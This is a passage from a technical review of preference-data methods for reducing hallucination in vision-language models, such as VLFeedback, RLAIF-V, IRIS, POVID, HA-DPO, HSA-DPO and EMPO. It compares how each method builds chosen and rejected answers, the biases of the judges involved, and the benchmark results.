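VLFeedback also reports supervised training on answers from GPT-4V, the top-rated model, without any rejected responses. This reached 1582.5 on MME perception and 50.7 on MM-Vet, slightly better on both than Silkie, which learned from the rankings. But supervised training weakened performance on MathVista and MMMU, two harder reasoning benchmarks, while Silkie improved on both.

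Li and colleagues needed many ranked pairs. Performance on MME and MM-Vet barely changed until they used more than a fifth of the data (about 16,000 prompts). The MM-Vet score then rose from 45.1 to 49.9 with the full dataset. RLHF-V reduced hallucination with only 1,400 prompts, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because MME and MM-Vet mostly measure general ability. Still, it is plausible that training needs many pairs when the answers come from different models and Y_n is large.

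### Author and helpfulness as hidden cues

The average ratings differ a lot between models. These are five of the 12 from the 2023 version:

| Model | Overall score | Ethics | Visual faithfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 4.70 | 4.96 | 4.59 | 4.54 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 3.98 | 4.84 | 3.63 | 3.47 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 3.94 | 4.86 | 3.62 | 3.33 |
| LLaVA-RLHF-13B | 3.88 | 4.75 | 3.40 | 3.49 |
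| MMICL-Vicuna-13B | 2.34 | 4.01 | 1.51 | 1.51 |

GPT-4V rated its own answers highest by a wide margin. It was probably the strongest model in the pool, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may also favour its own characteristics and detailed answers. The ratings don't show how much each explanation contributes. They are also not very stable. In the 2024 version, GPT-4V still averages 4.70, but LLaVA-1.5-13B drops from 3.98 to 3.06, and the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B ranks second at 3.95.

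Whatever the reason for GPT-4V's lead, the preferences also correlate with which model wrote each answer. Four models are drawn at random from 12 for each prompt, so GPT-4V answers a third of the prompts. It appears in three of the six pairs for each of those prompts, or one sixth of all pairs before ties are removed, and it is usually the chosen response. MMICL appears just as often and is usually rejected. A policy can widen its margins on these pairs by writing more like GPT-4V and less like MMICL, without using the image. In RLHF-V's equation, this difference in style is shallow bias, Y_s.

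Another problem is that the faithfulness ratings closely track the helpfulness ratings. For each of the 12 models, the two averages are within 0.3 points of each other. Li and colleagues suggest that an answer's perceived helpfulness influences how GPT-4V judges its faithfulness. The ratings could also be close because a false description of a picture is usually unhelpful. They aren't simply copies of each other, since the two LLaVA-RLHF models, unlike the rest, average lower on faithfulness than on helpfulness. But if helpfulness does influence the faithfulness rating, a detailed answer gets credit for its detail twice.

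### Where the judge goes wrong

In the 2023 version, three human annotators compared answers from 100 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4V 83.1% of the time on average. The 2024 version repeated the check with 200 pairs and found 76% agreement on average, the same rate as between the human annotators. Zhang and colleagues later found a similar rate, 74%, for GPT-4o.

An average can hide systematic errors, and Li and colleagues describe two pairs where every annotator disagreed with GPT-4V. In the first, the question was whether there was an analog clock with a white frame on the wall. All the annotators said there was. GPT-4V gave full marks to the answer that there wasn't, and gave the correct answer 1 for visual faithfulness. DPO on this pair would train the model to answer that there is no such clock.

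The second prompt asked for the main objects in a picture of a barn. One answer was a long description of two cows. It wrongly called the picture black and white and mentioned ear tags that the annotators considered a hallucination. GPT-4V identified the first error but not the second, and gave the answer 4 for helpfulness and 3 for faithfulness. The other answer was a single sentence about a cow and a calf. GPT-4V judged that there was no calf and gave the answer 1 on both measures. Both answers received 5 for ethics, which made their overall scores 4.0 and 2.3.

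The two cases also show that GPT-4V rated helpfulness inconsistently. It rated the answer about the clock 5 for helpfulness despite judging it false, but rated the answer about the calf 1 because of the supposed error. A single mistake can therefore lower one rating in some pairs and two in others.

The barn example fits a broader concern about style bias. Li and colleagues warn that GPT-4V may favour "verbose yet inaccurate responses". Silkie's answers on MMHal-Bench are somewhat longer than Qwen-VL-Chat's, averaging 27.3 words instead of 22.3. Li and colleagues take the poor results of the "longest as best" baseline as a sign that vision-language models may not be prone to gaining reward through length. I think this conclusion is too strong, because the baseline only shows that length alone makes bad pairs. GPT-4V's ratings could still favour length to some extent.

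The judge may also have position bias, favouring an answer because of its place in the list. To save money, Li and colleagues had GPT-4V rate all four answers on all three aspects in a single request, so it could see the other answers while rating each one. Position bias adds noise to the ratings if the order is random, but if some models tend to come first, position becomes another cue to which model wrote the answer. "Longest as best" and "GPT-4V as best" test for length and authorship, but not position.

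Some of the errors occur because the judge misreads the image. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4V regularly misjudged which objects were in an image and how many there were. For RefoMB, a benchmark of 360 prompts about 120 images, they therefore used a text-only version of GPT-4 as the judge and gave it a description of each image, averaging 706 words, that people had checked and extended. Human annotators agreed with 96 of 100 of its verdicts, compared with 85 of 100 for MMHal-Bench, which gives GPT-4 much less information about each image. Writing such descriptions for the 67,000 images in VLFeedback would be too expensive.

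### RLAIF-V: checking one claim at a time

Yu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on RLHF-V, designed RLAIF-V to avoid both mixing responses from different sources and using an overall rating. All candidate answers come from the policy, with the same image, prompt and sampling settings but different random seeds. The chosen and rejected responses therefore have similar styles and cannot be told apart by their source.

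The judge is an open vision-language model. Such models are unreliable when they have to rate a long answer as a whole, so Yu and colleagues broke the task into steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own, leaving out opinions.
2. It turns each claim into a yes/no question.
3. The judge looks at the image and gives a probability for "yes" and one for "no".
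4. If "no" is more probable, the judge has rejected the claim.

The answer's score is minus the number of rejected claims:

$$S(y) = -n_{\text{rej}}, \qquad n_{\text{rej}} = \left|\{\, i : p_{\text{no}}(c_i) > p_{\text{yes}}(c_i) \,\}\right|$$

Here c_i is the i-th claim in the answer y. For steps 1 and 2, Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model, on examples from Llama 3 70B.

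Take the two captions of the dining table again. With made-up probabilities, the judge might answer as follows:

| Question | Yes | No | Caption with the cup | Caption with the fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a dining table? | 0.95 | 0.03 | accepted | accepted |
| Is there a bowl on the table? | 0.90 | 0.06 | accepted | accepted |
| Is there a cup on the table? | 0.85 | 0.10 | accepted | not in the caption |
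| Is there a fork on the table? | 0.25 | 0.68 | not in the caption | rejected |
| Is the table beside the window? | 0.80 | 0.12 | accepted | accepted |
| **Score** | | | **0** | **−1** |

The caption with the cup becomes the chosen response. If the judge misses the cup, both captions score −1, so they tie and form no pair. If it answers "yes" too readily and accepts the fork, both score 0 and tie again. The label is reversed only if the judge makes both mistakes. In this example, a single mistake about an object loses a training pair but does not produce a wrong one, whereas GPT-4V's mistake about the clock ranked the wrong answer first. There is also no position bias between answers, because the judge never sees two of them together.

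The score depends on how the language model splits the text. "A fork lies next to the bowl" could become one claim or two, that there is a fork and that it is next to the bowl. If it becomes two, a single invented fork would lower the score by two points.

### Length filter and training rounds

Counting false claims tends to favour short answers. If a model gets one claim in ten wrong, an answer with 20 claims has two errors on average, and one with five claims has half an error. The shorter answer will usually be preferred, even though the model is equally accurate in both. Sampling from a single model doesn't prevent this, because its answers still vary in length.

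To counter this bias, Yu and colleagues dropped pairs in which the chosen response was too short, until the average difference in length between chosen and rejected responses was less than one word. Individual pairs can still differ greatly in length. To save training time, they also kept at most two pairs per prompt, picked at random.

The policy changes during training, so the answers it generated beforehand become less typical of its output. Yu and colleagues therefore trained in four rounds with 4,000 prompts each. At the start of each round, the latest policy generated new answers and the judge scored them. For a 7-billion-parameter model, collecting the data took 48 hours on eight A100 GPUs and training took six hours.

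### Results with an open judge

Yu and colleagues used LLaVA-NeXT, a 34-billion-parameter model, to judge the answers of LLaVA 1.5 7B. In a second setup, OmniLMM 12B judged its own answers. The MHumanEval row gives the share of answers with any type of hallucination. MMStar is a general benchmark. The RefoMB rows give how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to GPT-4V's.

| Measure | LLaVA 1.5 7B | with RLAIF-V | OmniLMM 12B | with RLAIF-V | GPT-4V |
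|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, response level | 54.5% | 10.5% | 19.4% | 4.5% | 13.6% |
| Object HalBench, mention level | 27.8% | 5.2% | 10.9% | 2.9% | 7.3% |
| MHumanEval | 67.1% | 44.5% | 52.7% | 35.6% | 45.9% |
| MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate | 63.5% | 32.3% | 36.5% | 32.3% | 28.1% |
| AMBER, yes/no accuracy | 73.5% | 76.8% | 86.5% | 88.0% | 83.4% |
| MMStar | 33.3 | 35.4 | 39.7 | 40.9 | 50.4 |
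| RefoMB, trustworthiness | 36.9% | 47.2% | 44.7% | 58.1% | 50.0% |
| RefoMB, overall | 16.2% | 22.5% | 18.5% | 28.3% | 50.0% |

RLAIF-V cut LLaVA 1.5's response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench by 81% without human annotation or a proprietary model. The tuned model hallucinated less than its judge, LLaVA-NeXT, whose rates were 12.6% on Object HalBench and 53.4% on MHumanEval.

A model can learn to be more accurate than its judge, or learn from judging itself, because answering a yes/no question is easier than writing a whole description without a mistake. A question such as "Is there a fork on the table?" also leaves out most of the surrounding text that makes a fork seem likely. OmniLMM could therefore reject claims that it had made itself.

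The reduction is much smaller when people look for all types of error. On MHumanEval, LLaVA 1.5's rate fell by about a third, and 44.5% of its answers still contained a hallucination. RLHF-V also improved much more on Object HalBench than in the human evaluation.

### How much the claim splitting matters

Yu and colleagues tested the judging method separately by having the judge give each answer one overall score, using a long prompt with several criteria. They also tried a smaller judge and trained on the same number of pairs from VLFeedback. Pair agreement is the share of pairs in which human evaluators found the chosen response at least as good as the rejected one.

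| Source of pairs | Pair agreement | Object HalBench, response level | AMBER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 96.7% | 20.6% | 80.5% |
| Without claim splitting | 66.7% | 53.1% | 73.5% |
| With OmniLMM 12B as judge | 90.0% | 33.0% | 75.2% |
| VLFeedback | 92.3% | 37.9% | 72.8% |

Without claim splitting, the hallucination rate was 53.1%, almost the same as the untuned model's 54.5%. The judge and sampling method were the same as in the first row, so this is good evidence that claim splitting caused the difference between the two results.

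The comparison with VLFeedback is harder to interpret because its answers come from other models and its ratings also reward helpfulness. Higher pair agreement doesn't always mean less hallucination. OmniLMM's pairs had slightly lower agreement than VLFeedback's but led to a lower hallucination rate. This fits the idea that the source of the answers and the judging criteria matter, as well as label accuracy.

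The 92.3% agreement that Yu and colleagues reported for VLFeedback and the 83.1% that Li and colleagues reported in 2023 measure different things. Li and colleagues had annotators compare the overall quality of two answers and checked how often their preference matched GPT-4V's. Yu and colleagues counted a pair as correct if the chosen response was at least as good as the other, so ties counted as agreement.

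Ties can greatly raise a judge's measured agreement with humans. Suppose human evaluators find the two answers equally good in 40 of 100 pairs, and either choice counts as correct for those pairs. A judge that picks at random gets all 40 right, plus about 30 of the other 60, for an agreement of 70%. If only clear preferences count, the same judge gets about 50%. The 66.7% agreement without claim splitting could therefore be close to chance, which would explain why training on those pairs achieved so little.

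The samples may also have been small. 96.7%, 90.0% and 66.7% correspond to 29, 27 and 20 out of 30, which suggests the evaluators checked 30 pairs per method or some multiple of that. With 30 pairs, the difference between 96.7% and 90.0% would be only two pairs. The gap to 66.7% is much larger and harder to attribute to chance.

### What a count of false claims leaves unrewarded

RLAIF-V's score penalises false claims but doesn't reward true ones. Compare three captions of the dining table:

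| Caption | Rejected claims | Score | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A dining table holds a bowl and a cup beside the window." | 0 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| "A dining table." | 0 | 0 | 1 of 3 |
| "A dining table holds a bowl and a fork beside the window." | 1 | −1 | 2 of 3 |

The first two captions are tied, so no pair trains the model to prefer the first. The second also beats the third, although it leaves out the bowl. The length filter would probably remove that pair, but it can't create one that rewards the model for mentioning the cup. Vague wording isn't penalized either, so "some tableware" scores the same as "a bowl and a cup" if the judge accepts both. Opinions don't affect the score, because the language model leaves them out when it splits the answer into claims.

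Scoring by the percentage of rejected claims instead would let a model make up for errors by adding more true statements. A long description with two false claims out of ten has a rejection rate of 20%, while the caption with the fork has one out of four, or 25%. The long description would rank higher despite having more hallucinations.

Yu and colleagues tried the percentage version, and it did worse. Pair agreement fell from 96.7% to 83.3%, and the hallucination rate rose from 13.3% to 27.1% on Object HalBench and from 41.8% to 53.4% on MHumanEval. These benchmarks don't reward completeness, so they can't show whether the percentage version led to fuller descriptions.

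A later comparison in *IRIS* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on completeness. When describing AMBER's images, LLaVA 1.5 covers 50.4% of the annotated content with RLAIF-V and 50.1% without it. So the tuned model did not reduce hallucination simply by leaving things out, but it didn't learn to describe more of the image either.

The RefoMB results support the same conclusion. OmniLMM with RLAIF-V beat GPT-4V on trustworthiness in 58.1% of comparisons but won only 28.3% overall, when helpfulness also counted. Tuning had improved both figures. Yu and colleagues describe the result as "super GPT-4V trustworthiness", which is fair as long as it isn't taken as a claim about overall quality.

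### Judging without an outside model: IRIS

A model tuned with DPO can also judge answers, because its implicit reward gives each one a score. Yu and colleagues used this score to pick the best of several answers after training. With 32 candidates per prompt, the Object HalBench hallucination rate of LLaVA 1.5 with RLAIF-V fell further, from 10.5% to 6.8%. They had to divide the reward by the number of tokens to stop it from favouring short answers.

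IRIS uses a similar reward to build preference pairs. Li and colleagues first trained LLaVA-1.5 on 5,700 examples from the RLHF-V data with ordinary supervised training. The model then wrote five answers to each prompt. They scored each answer y by how much the latest training had raised its probability, once with the image and once without it:

$$r_{\text{image}}(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\left[\log \pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid v,x) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid v,x)\right]$$

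$$S(y) = r_{\text{image}}(y) - \gamma \max\left(0,\; r_{\text{text}}(y) - r_{\text{image}}(y)\right)$$

Here v is the image, x is the text prompt and |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. π_new is the latest version of the model, and π_old is the version before it. r_text is the same reward as r_image but without the image. γ, which Li and colleagues set to 0.7, controls the penalty for answers that gained more probability without the image than with it. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen response and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one.

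Suppose the caption with the cup has an r_image of 0.10 and an r_text of 0.04. It gets no penalty and scores 0.10. The caption with the fork has an r_image of 0.08 and an r_text of 0.14, perhaps because forks are common in text about tables. Its score is 0.08 − 0.7 × 0.06, or about 0.04. The penalty widens the gap between the captions from 0.02 to about 0.06.

This method needs no judge model, but it still depends on human feedback. In the first round, the score measures how much training on the RLHF-V data raised an answer's probability, so the scores are based on human-corrected answers. If a pair fails a length check or its order clearly conflicts with the human data, the RLHF-V answer replaces the chosen response. Li and colleagues' claim to use no external feedback therefore applies only to the scoring in the preference rounds.

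Two rounds of IRIS reduced the response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 54.7% to 8.7%. Li and colleagues list RLAIF-V at 16.0%, but Yu and colleagues reported 10.5%, so IRIS's advantage may be small. On MMHal-Bench, which has more varied questions, IRIS reduced the hallucination rate only from 59% to 50%, while the same table lists RLAIF-V at 38%. Collecting data for 1,000 prompts took 0.26 hours with IRIS and 3.00 with RLAIF-V, although on different hardware.

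The new way of scoring answers accounts for only part of the improvement. Supervised training on the RLHF-V data had already brought the Object HalBench rate down to 24.0%. Standard DPO on the self-scored pairs lowered it to 18.0%, and it fell to 8.7% after Li and colleagues added two terms to the loss. One makes the chosen response more probable with the original image than with a noisy copy, and the other keeps the chosen response's probability from falling.

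They also compared scores while keeping the full loss. The rate was 14.1% when scoring with the image alone, 15.2% when scoring without the image, and 8.6% with the combined score. A score that ignores the image was thus almost as good for choosing pairs as the image-only score. However, two runs with the image-only score gave AMBER hallucination rates of 14.5% and 12.8%, so some of the differences between scores may be due to chance.

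A model that scores its own answers can also reinforce its weaknesses. On LLaVA-Bench, the 7-billion-parameter model's overall score rose from 55.7 to 56.4 after two rounds, but its score for complex reasoning fell from 64.8 to 57.5. A third round brought the overall score down to 53.2, below that of the untuned model.

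## Text edited by a language model: POVID and HA-DPO

Developers can have a language model edit one answer of the pair to produce the other, which gives them more control over how the two differ than ranking finished answers does.

POVID and HA-DPO both use a GPT model to edit answers, but in opposite directions. In POVID, GPT-4V adds errors to an answer assumed to be correct, which produces the rejected response. HA-DPO starts from the vision-language model's own flawed answer, and GPT-4 corrects it to make the chosen response. HA-DPO is therefore closer to RLHF-V than to POVID. After the correction, GPT-4 rewrites both answers, so even the rejected response is synthetic text, which makes HA-DPO easy to mistake for error injection.

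### POVID: errors added to training answers

In *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) randomly selected about 17,000 examples from LLaVA-Instruct-150K, a dataset that LLaVA's developers had already used for supervised training. They used the original answers as the chosen responses and had GPT-4V write the rejected ones, giving it the image, the question, the original answer and one of two prompts.

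The prompt for captions is an instruction to write a confusing version that keeps the main meaning but is wrong about the image. The suggested errors are adding objects that often appear in such scenes but are absent from this one, changing the number of objects or the relationships between them, and altering attributes such as colour.

The other prompt is for questions. If the original answer is short, GPT-4V replaces it with a wrong one. If the question needs reasoning, GPT-4V writes both the chosen and the rejected response, so both have the same format, a reason followed by a result. The chosen response is based on the original answer, and the rejected response has an error in its reason. GPT-4V changes the result only if the faulty reason leads to a different one, so a rejected response can still have the right result.

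Suppose the training answer for the dining-table photograph is "A dining table holds a bowl and a cup beside the window." GPT-4V could replace "cup" with "fork", which gives the pair from the earlier sections. It could also keep the cup and add the fork: "A dining table holds a bowl, a cup and a fork beside the window." The second edit makes the rejected response both wrong and longer than the training answer.

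Zhou and colleagues print an example with this problem. The photograph shows two men in a small boat with a television. In the rejected response, GPT-4V added fishing poles and described the standing man as sitting and both men as watching the television. It also left out the mention of a headscarf and changed "leisurely activity" to "relaxing day on the water", although neither change was needed. The rejected response has 107 words and the chosen one has 89. If GPT-4V often adds objects, length becomes a shortcut for telling the two responses apart, but Zhou and colleagues don't report average lengths.

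### What LLaVA learned from injected errors

POVID also has a second training stage, which uses answers produced from noisy images. Zhou and colleagues tested the injected errors separately on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5:

| Measure | LLaVA-1.5 | Injected errors only | Full POVID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response-level hallucination rate | 66.8% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| Mention-level hallucination rate | 12.7% | 6.3% | 5.4% |
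| POPE | 85.9 | 86.0 | 86.9 |
| MMHal-Bench score | 2.42 | 2.65 | 2.69 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 63.4 | 67.5 | 68.7 |
| MM-Vet | 30.5 | 30.9 | 31.8 |

Injected errors account for most of the large reduction in invented objects in the model's descriptions, but they had almost no effect on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a given object is present. Perhaps the model mainly learned to stop naming objects out of habit. The full method raised the LLaVA-Bench score for detailed description from 53.4 to 60.1, so by that measure the descriptions didn't become less useful. Zhou and colleagues don't report object recall.

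They also tuned the same model with DPO on other datasets. The response-level rate was 44.6% with RLHF-V's corrections, 54.0% with LLaVA-RLHF's human comparisons and 56.3% with VLFeedback. Injection did better than all three, but the datasets differ in size, RLHF-V's annotators had corrected Muffin's mistakes rather than LLaVA's, and POVID's training images come from COCO, as do the test images.

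Later tests of POVID gave mixed results. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, tested the released POVID model and found a response-level hallucination rate of 35.9% on Object HalBench, compared with 56.5% for LLaVA-1.5. Its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench was unchanged at 56.2%. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, ran plain DPO on the POVID dataset. The Object HalBench rate fell only from 52.3% to 48.9%, and the MMHal-Bench rate rose from 52.7% to 56.0%. Their run used different training settings and left out the noisy images, so it's hard to say why the effect was so small.

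One limit of injection is that GPT-4V has to predict which errors LLaVA would make. "Fork" is a likely error for a dining table. If GPT-4V writes "telescope" instead, LLaVA learns almost nothing from the error. The update still raises the score of "cup", but LLaVA had already learned from the correct answer containing that word in supervised training.

### HA-DPO: GPT-4 corrects the model's description

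Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, used images from Visual Genome, a dataset with written descriptions of many separate regions in each image. They built the pairs in four steps:

1. The vision-language model describes an image in detail.
2. GPT-4 receives the sentences of this description and the dataset's region descriptions, but not the image. It labels each sentence as correct, hallucinated or impossible to judge, and rewrites the hallucinated ones.
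3. GPT-4 rewrites both the original and the corrected description in three different ways. The prompt tells it not to change or add any detail.
4. GPT-4 also turns the descriptions into questions, each with a right and a wrong answer.

From 2,000 images, this produced 6,000 correct descriptions, 6,000 hallucinated ones and about 10,000 question-and-answer pairs, for a total of 16,000 pairs.

Now suppose the model describes the dining table as holding "a bowl and a fork beside the window", and the annotations list a table, a bowl and a cup but no window. GPT-4 changes the fork to a cup. It may also remove the window, because nothing in the annotations mentions one. After rewriting, the pair could look like this:

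- Chosen: "On the dining table are a bowl and a cup."
- Rejected: "Beside the window stands a dining table with a bowl and a fork on it."

The two responses diverge at the model's own mistake, so the pair targets an error the model really makes. But the pair also marks the mention of the window as wrong, although the window is in the image.

GPT-4 makes this kind of mistake in the example Zhao and colleagues give, a description of people skiing. It labels a sentence about a blue sky with clouds as a hallucination because no region description mentions the sky. It does the same to a sentence about trees and a snow-covered slope, and replaces it with one about skiers on a "snowy hill".

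The corrections can also add content. In the skiing example, GPT-4 replaces a false sentence with one about a woman smiling at the camera, a detail the model had left out. Training on HA-DPO's chosen responses can therefore reward fuller descriptions, which training on RLHF-V's seldom does. However, the new content comes from the annotations, and the model may not be able to detect it in the image.

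### Why HA-DPO rewrites both answers

Zhao and colleagues first tried using the model's description as the rejected response and GPT-4's correction as the chosen one. The two versions differed in style as well as accuracy. During training on these pairs, the model gradually lost the ability to answer questions and began to repeat the same word or sentence.

To measure the damage, they tuned MiniGPT-4, an early open vision-language model, and calculated what share of the word sequences in its descriptions were distinct. The table shows the results for four-word sequences, 98.0% of which were distinct before tuning.

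| β | Without style matching | With style matching |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.9% | 90.0% |
| 0.3 | 62.3% | 93.4% |
| 0.5 | 74.6% | 93.9% |
| 1.0 | 91.8% | 95.4% |

The damage was worst at the smallest β, which lets the policy move furthest from the reference model. With style matching, the descriptions stayed fairly varied at every setting.

The DPO gradient helps explain this collapse. When one answer is in GPT-4's style and the other in the model's, little of the gradient cancels, so most of the update goes into style and makes the model's usual wording less likely. RLHF-V also uses the model's own answers as rejected responses without this kind of collapse, probably because its annotators change only a few segments, leaving most of the model's wording in both answers.

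This is good evidence that large differences in style can destabilise training. It doesn't show how much style matching reduces hallucination, because Zhao and colleagues compared only fluency and training stability with and without it.

Rewriting also doesn't remove every unintended cue. In the skiing example, the first rewrite of the hallucinated description has 83 words, while that of the corrected one has 38. The other rewrites show a similar gap. Despite its instructions, GPT-4 also added details to the hallucinated version, such as skiers descending "joyfully" past "lush" trees. If this example is typical, a policy could widen its margins by writing shorter and plainer descriptions.

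### HA-DPO's results

Zhao and colleagues tuned three models and tested them on POPE. They also introduced the sentence-level hallucination ratio (SHR). A model describes 200 Visual Genome images, and SHR is the share of its sentences that GPT-4 labels as hallucinated. For this test, they gave GPT-4 extra human-written facts about each image.

| Model | POPE accuracy, adversarial | Share of "yes" answers | SHR |
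|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 51.3% → 75.7% | 98.4% → 52.7% | 47.3% → 44.4% |
| InstructBLIP 13B | 74.5% → 80.7% | 69.4% → 55.4% | 51.2% → 49.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 79.8% → 81.5% | 60.9% → 56.2% | 36.7% → 34.0% |

MiniGPT-4 improved greatly on POPE from a low starting point. The untuned model answered "yes" to almost everything, which gives an accuracy of about 50% on this benchmark. HA-DPO taught it to say "no", and the question-and-answer pairs may have helped. For MiniGPT-4 but not the other two models, Zhao and colleagues also added a supervised loss on ordinary training data, which could explain part of the gain.

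HA-DPO had a small effect on descriptions, lowering SHR by two to three percentage points in all three models. On MME, which tests general ability, MiniGPT-4's total score rose from 932 to 1,326, while LLaVA-1.5's cognition score fell from 355.7 to 313.9.

Liu and colleagues later tested the released LLaVA-1.5 version of HA-DPO. After tuning, its response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 56.5% to 44.9%, but its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench rose from 56.2% to 61.5%.

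### When the chosen response is false

Both methods assume that the chosen response is correct. Zhou and colleagues call the original answers in POVID "ground truth", but report no check that those answers match the images. There is reason to doubt that they do, because a language model wrote much of this kind of training data from written annotations.

If the training answer itself mentions a fork by mistake, as in "A dining table holds a bowl and a fork beside the window," POVID would make that answer the chosen response. The effect on "fork" would then depend on which word GPT-4V changes to create the rejected response.

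| GPT-4V's edit | Rejected response | Direct effect on "fork" |
|---|---|---|
| "window" to "door" | "A dining table holds a bowl and a fork beside the door." | none, because the shared opening cancels |
| "bowl" to "plate" | "A dining table holds a plate and a fork beside the window." | more likely after "a bowl", less likely after "a plate" |
| "fork" to "cup" | "A dining table holds a bowl and a cup beside the window." | more likely, and the true answer is rejected |

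Supervised training on the false answer would make "fork" more likely every time. DPO makes it more likely only if the edit comes before the word or changes the word itself, so false statements do less harm than one might expect. Edits that change the word itself should be rare, since the prompt tells GPT-4V that its version must be wrong about the image. But GPT-4V does misread images, as it did with the clock in VLFeedback.

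None of these studies measures how many of POVID's chosen responses contain a false statement. For HA-DPO, one can make a rough estimate from Zhao and colleagues' check of GPT-4's labels on about 250 sentences from 20 images. When GPT-4 had only the Visual Genome annotations, about 13% of the sentences it accepted were hallucinated, and about 11% of those it labelled as hallucinated were correct. It had the same kind of information when it built the training pairs. If it was equally accurate there, roughly one in eight of the sentences it left unchanged in the chosen responses was false.

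SymMPO, a newer pipeline by Liu and colleagues, relies on a detailed image caption instead of human annotations. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open vision-language model, writes the caption. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, then compares several of the tuned model's answers with the caption and sorts their claims into consistent and inconsistent ones. It writes the chosen response from the consistent claims and the rejected response from the inconsistent ones. Using one model to write both should limit differences in style, but a correct claim about something the caption omits, such as a window, can end up in the rejected response.

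Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these captions miss fine visual details and add noise to the pairs. They suggest this is one reason SymMPO's hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 19.5%, while plain DPO's was 12.9%. That can't be the whole explanation, because the plain DPO run used pairs from the same pipeline.

### HSA-DPO: a trained detector and a rewriter

Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, also correct the model's own answers, but they use GPT-4 and GPT-4V only to train a cheaper detector. The GPT models examine a small set of answers sentence by sentence. They label each hallucination as an error about an object, an attribute or a relationship, explain the label and rate its severity:

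| Severity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | A minor detail that hardly affects the overall picture of the scene |
| 2 | A noticeable error, although the scene is still understandable |
| 3 | A major error or invention that changes how a reader understands the scene |

Xiao and colleagues then train InternVL-Chat-Plus, an open vision-language model, to produce the same labels. The trained model lists the errors in new answers, and LLaVA-1.5 13B uses the list to rewrite the answers. The original answer becomes the rejected response and the rewritten one the chosen response. They estimate that 16,000 pairs cost $600 this way, compared with $1,600 using GPT-4V and $4,800 using human annotators.

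Their version of DPO, called HSA-DPO, multiplies the log-ratio of the rejected response by its average severity S:

$$m = \hat r(y_w) - S\,\hat r(y_l)$$

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} s_j$$

As before, r̂ is the implicit reward, which is β times a response's log-ratio. T is the number of sentences in the rejected response, and s_j is the severity of hallucination in sentence j, or zero if there is none. Plain DPO corresponds to S = 1.

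This has a side effect on text that both answers share. A shared opening word adds β(1 − S)a_t to the margin, where a_t is its log-ratio, so the word cancels out only if S is 1. If the invented fork has a severity of 2 and the caption is a single sentence, S is 2. The policy can then increase the margin by making "A dining table holds a bowl and a" less likely, even though every word is correct. If the same error occurs in an eight-sentence description, S is 0.25. Training then makes the shared opening more likely and penalises the fork only a quarter as strongly as plain DPO. Severe errors get more weight than minor ones in answers of the same length, but a single error in a long answer gets less weight than it would without the severity score.

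In practice, the severity weights made little difference:

| Measure | LLaVA-1.5 | Plain DPO | HSA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, response level | 46.3% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| AMBER, answers with a hallucination | 36.4% | 15.5% | 13.4% |
| AMBER, coverage of annotated content | 51.0% | 47.8% | 47.3% |
| LLaVA-Bench | 72.5 | 79.3 | 80.5 |

Plain DPO on the same pairs accounts for nearly all of the improvement. On Object HalBench, the gap between the last two columns is about four descriptions out of 300. Dense DPO added similarly little in RLHF-V.

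The detector mattered far more. When LLaVA rewrote the answers without a list of errors, the Object HalBench rate after training was 42.1%, only slightly better than before. With coarse feedback from GPT-4V instead of sentence-level labels, it was 17.0%. A model can apparently fix its errors fairly well once they are pointed out, but it rarely finds them by itself when asked to rewrite a whole answer.

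The tuned model also covers less of the image. Coverage drops almost as much with plain DPO, so the pairs are probably the cause, perhaps because the rewriter often deletes a false statement without replacing it. Xiao and colleagues also found little improvement on relations and actions, partly, they believe, because the data contains few errors of these kinds.

Liu and colleagues confirmed HSA-DPO's large effect on Object HalBench, where it reduced the response-level hallucination rate of LLaVA-1.5 13B from 51.2% to 5.4%. HA-DPO achieved much less on the 7-billion-parameter version, although both methods correct the model's own errors. One possible reason is that GPT-4 rewrites both answers in HA-DPO, while HSA-DPO keeps the model's original wording in the rejected response and has a LLaVA model write the chosen one. The two methods also differ in model size, prompts and the quality of their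 error detection, so these results can't show whether the rewriting explains the gap.

### EMPO: changing one object at a time

EMPO, by Wu and colleagues, edits the image and the instruction instead of the answer. GPT-4o-mini picks out the objects mentioned in the instruction and the answer, and a detection model locates them in the image. Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator, then deletes 30% of these objects or replaces them with plausible alternatives. GPT-4o-mini makes matching changes to the instruction.

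In the version based on POVID's data, the vision-language model answers from the edited inputs, and its answer becomes the rejected response for the original image and instruction. The errors are therefore in the model's own wording, and nobody has to guess how it would phrase them. For the dining table, the image generator might replace the cup with a fork. The vision-language model then writes "A dining table holds a bowl and a fork beside the window", which is true of the edited image but not the original.

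Like Zhao and colleagues, Wu and colleagues found that text edited by a GPT model differed from the original in ways that hurt training. They therefore used automatic checks to make sure an edited instruction kept the original sentence structure but had a different meaning.

EMPO adds up three DPO losses. The first compares the chosen and rejected responses as usual. The other two keep the answer fixed. The second makes it more likely with the original image than with the edited one, and the third makes it more likely with the original instruction than with the edited one. EMPO gives words for the selected objects a weight of 0.7 and all other words 0.3.

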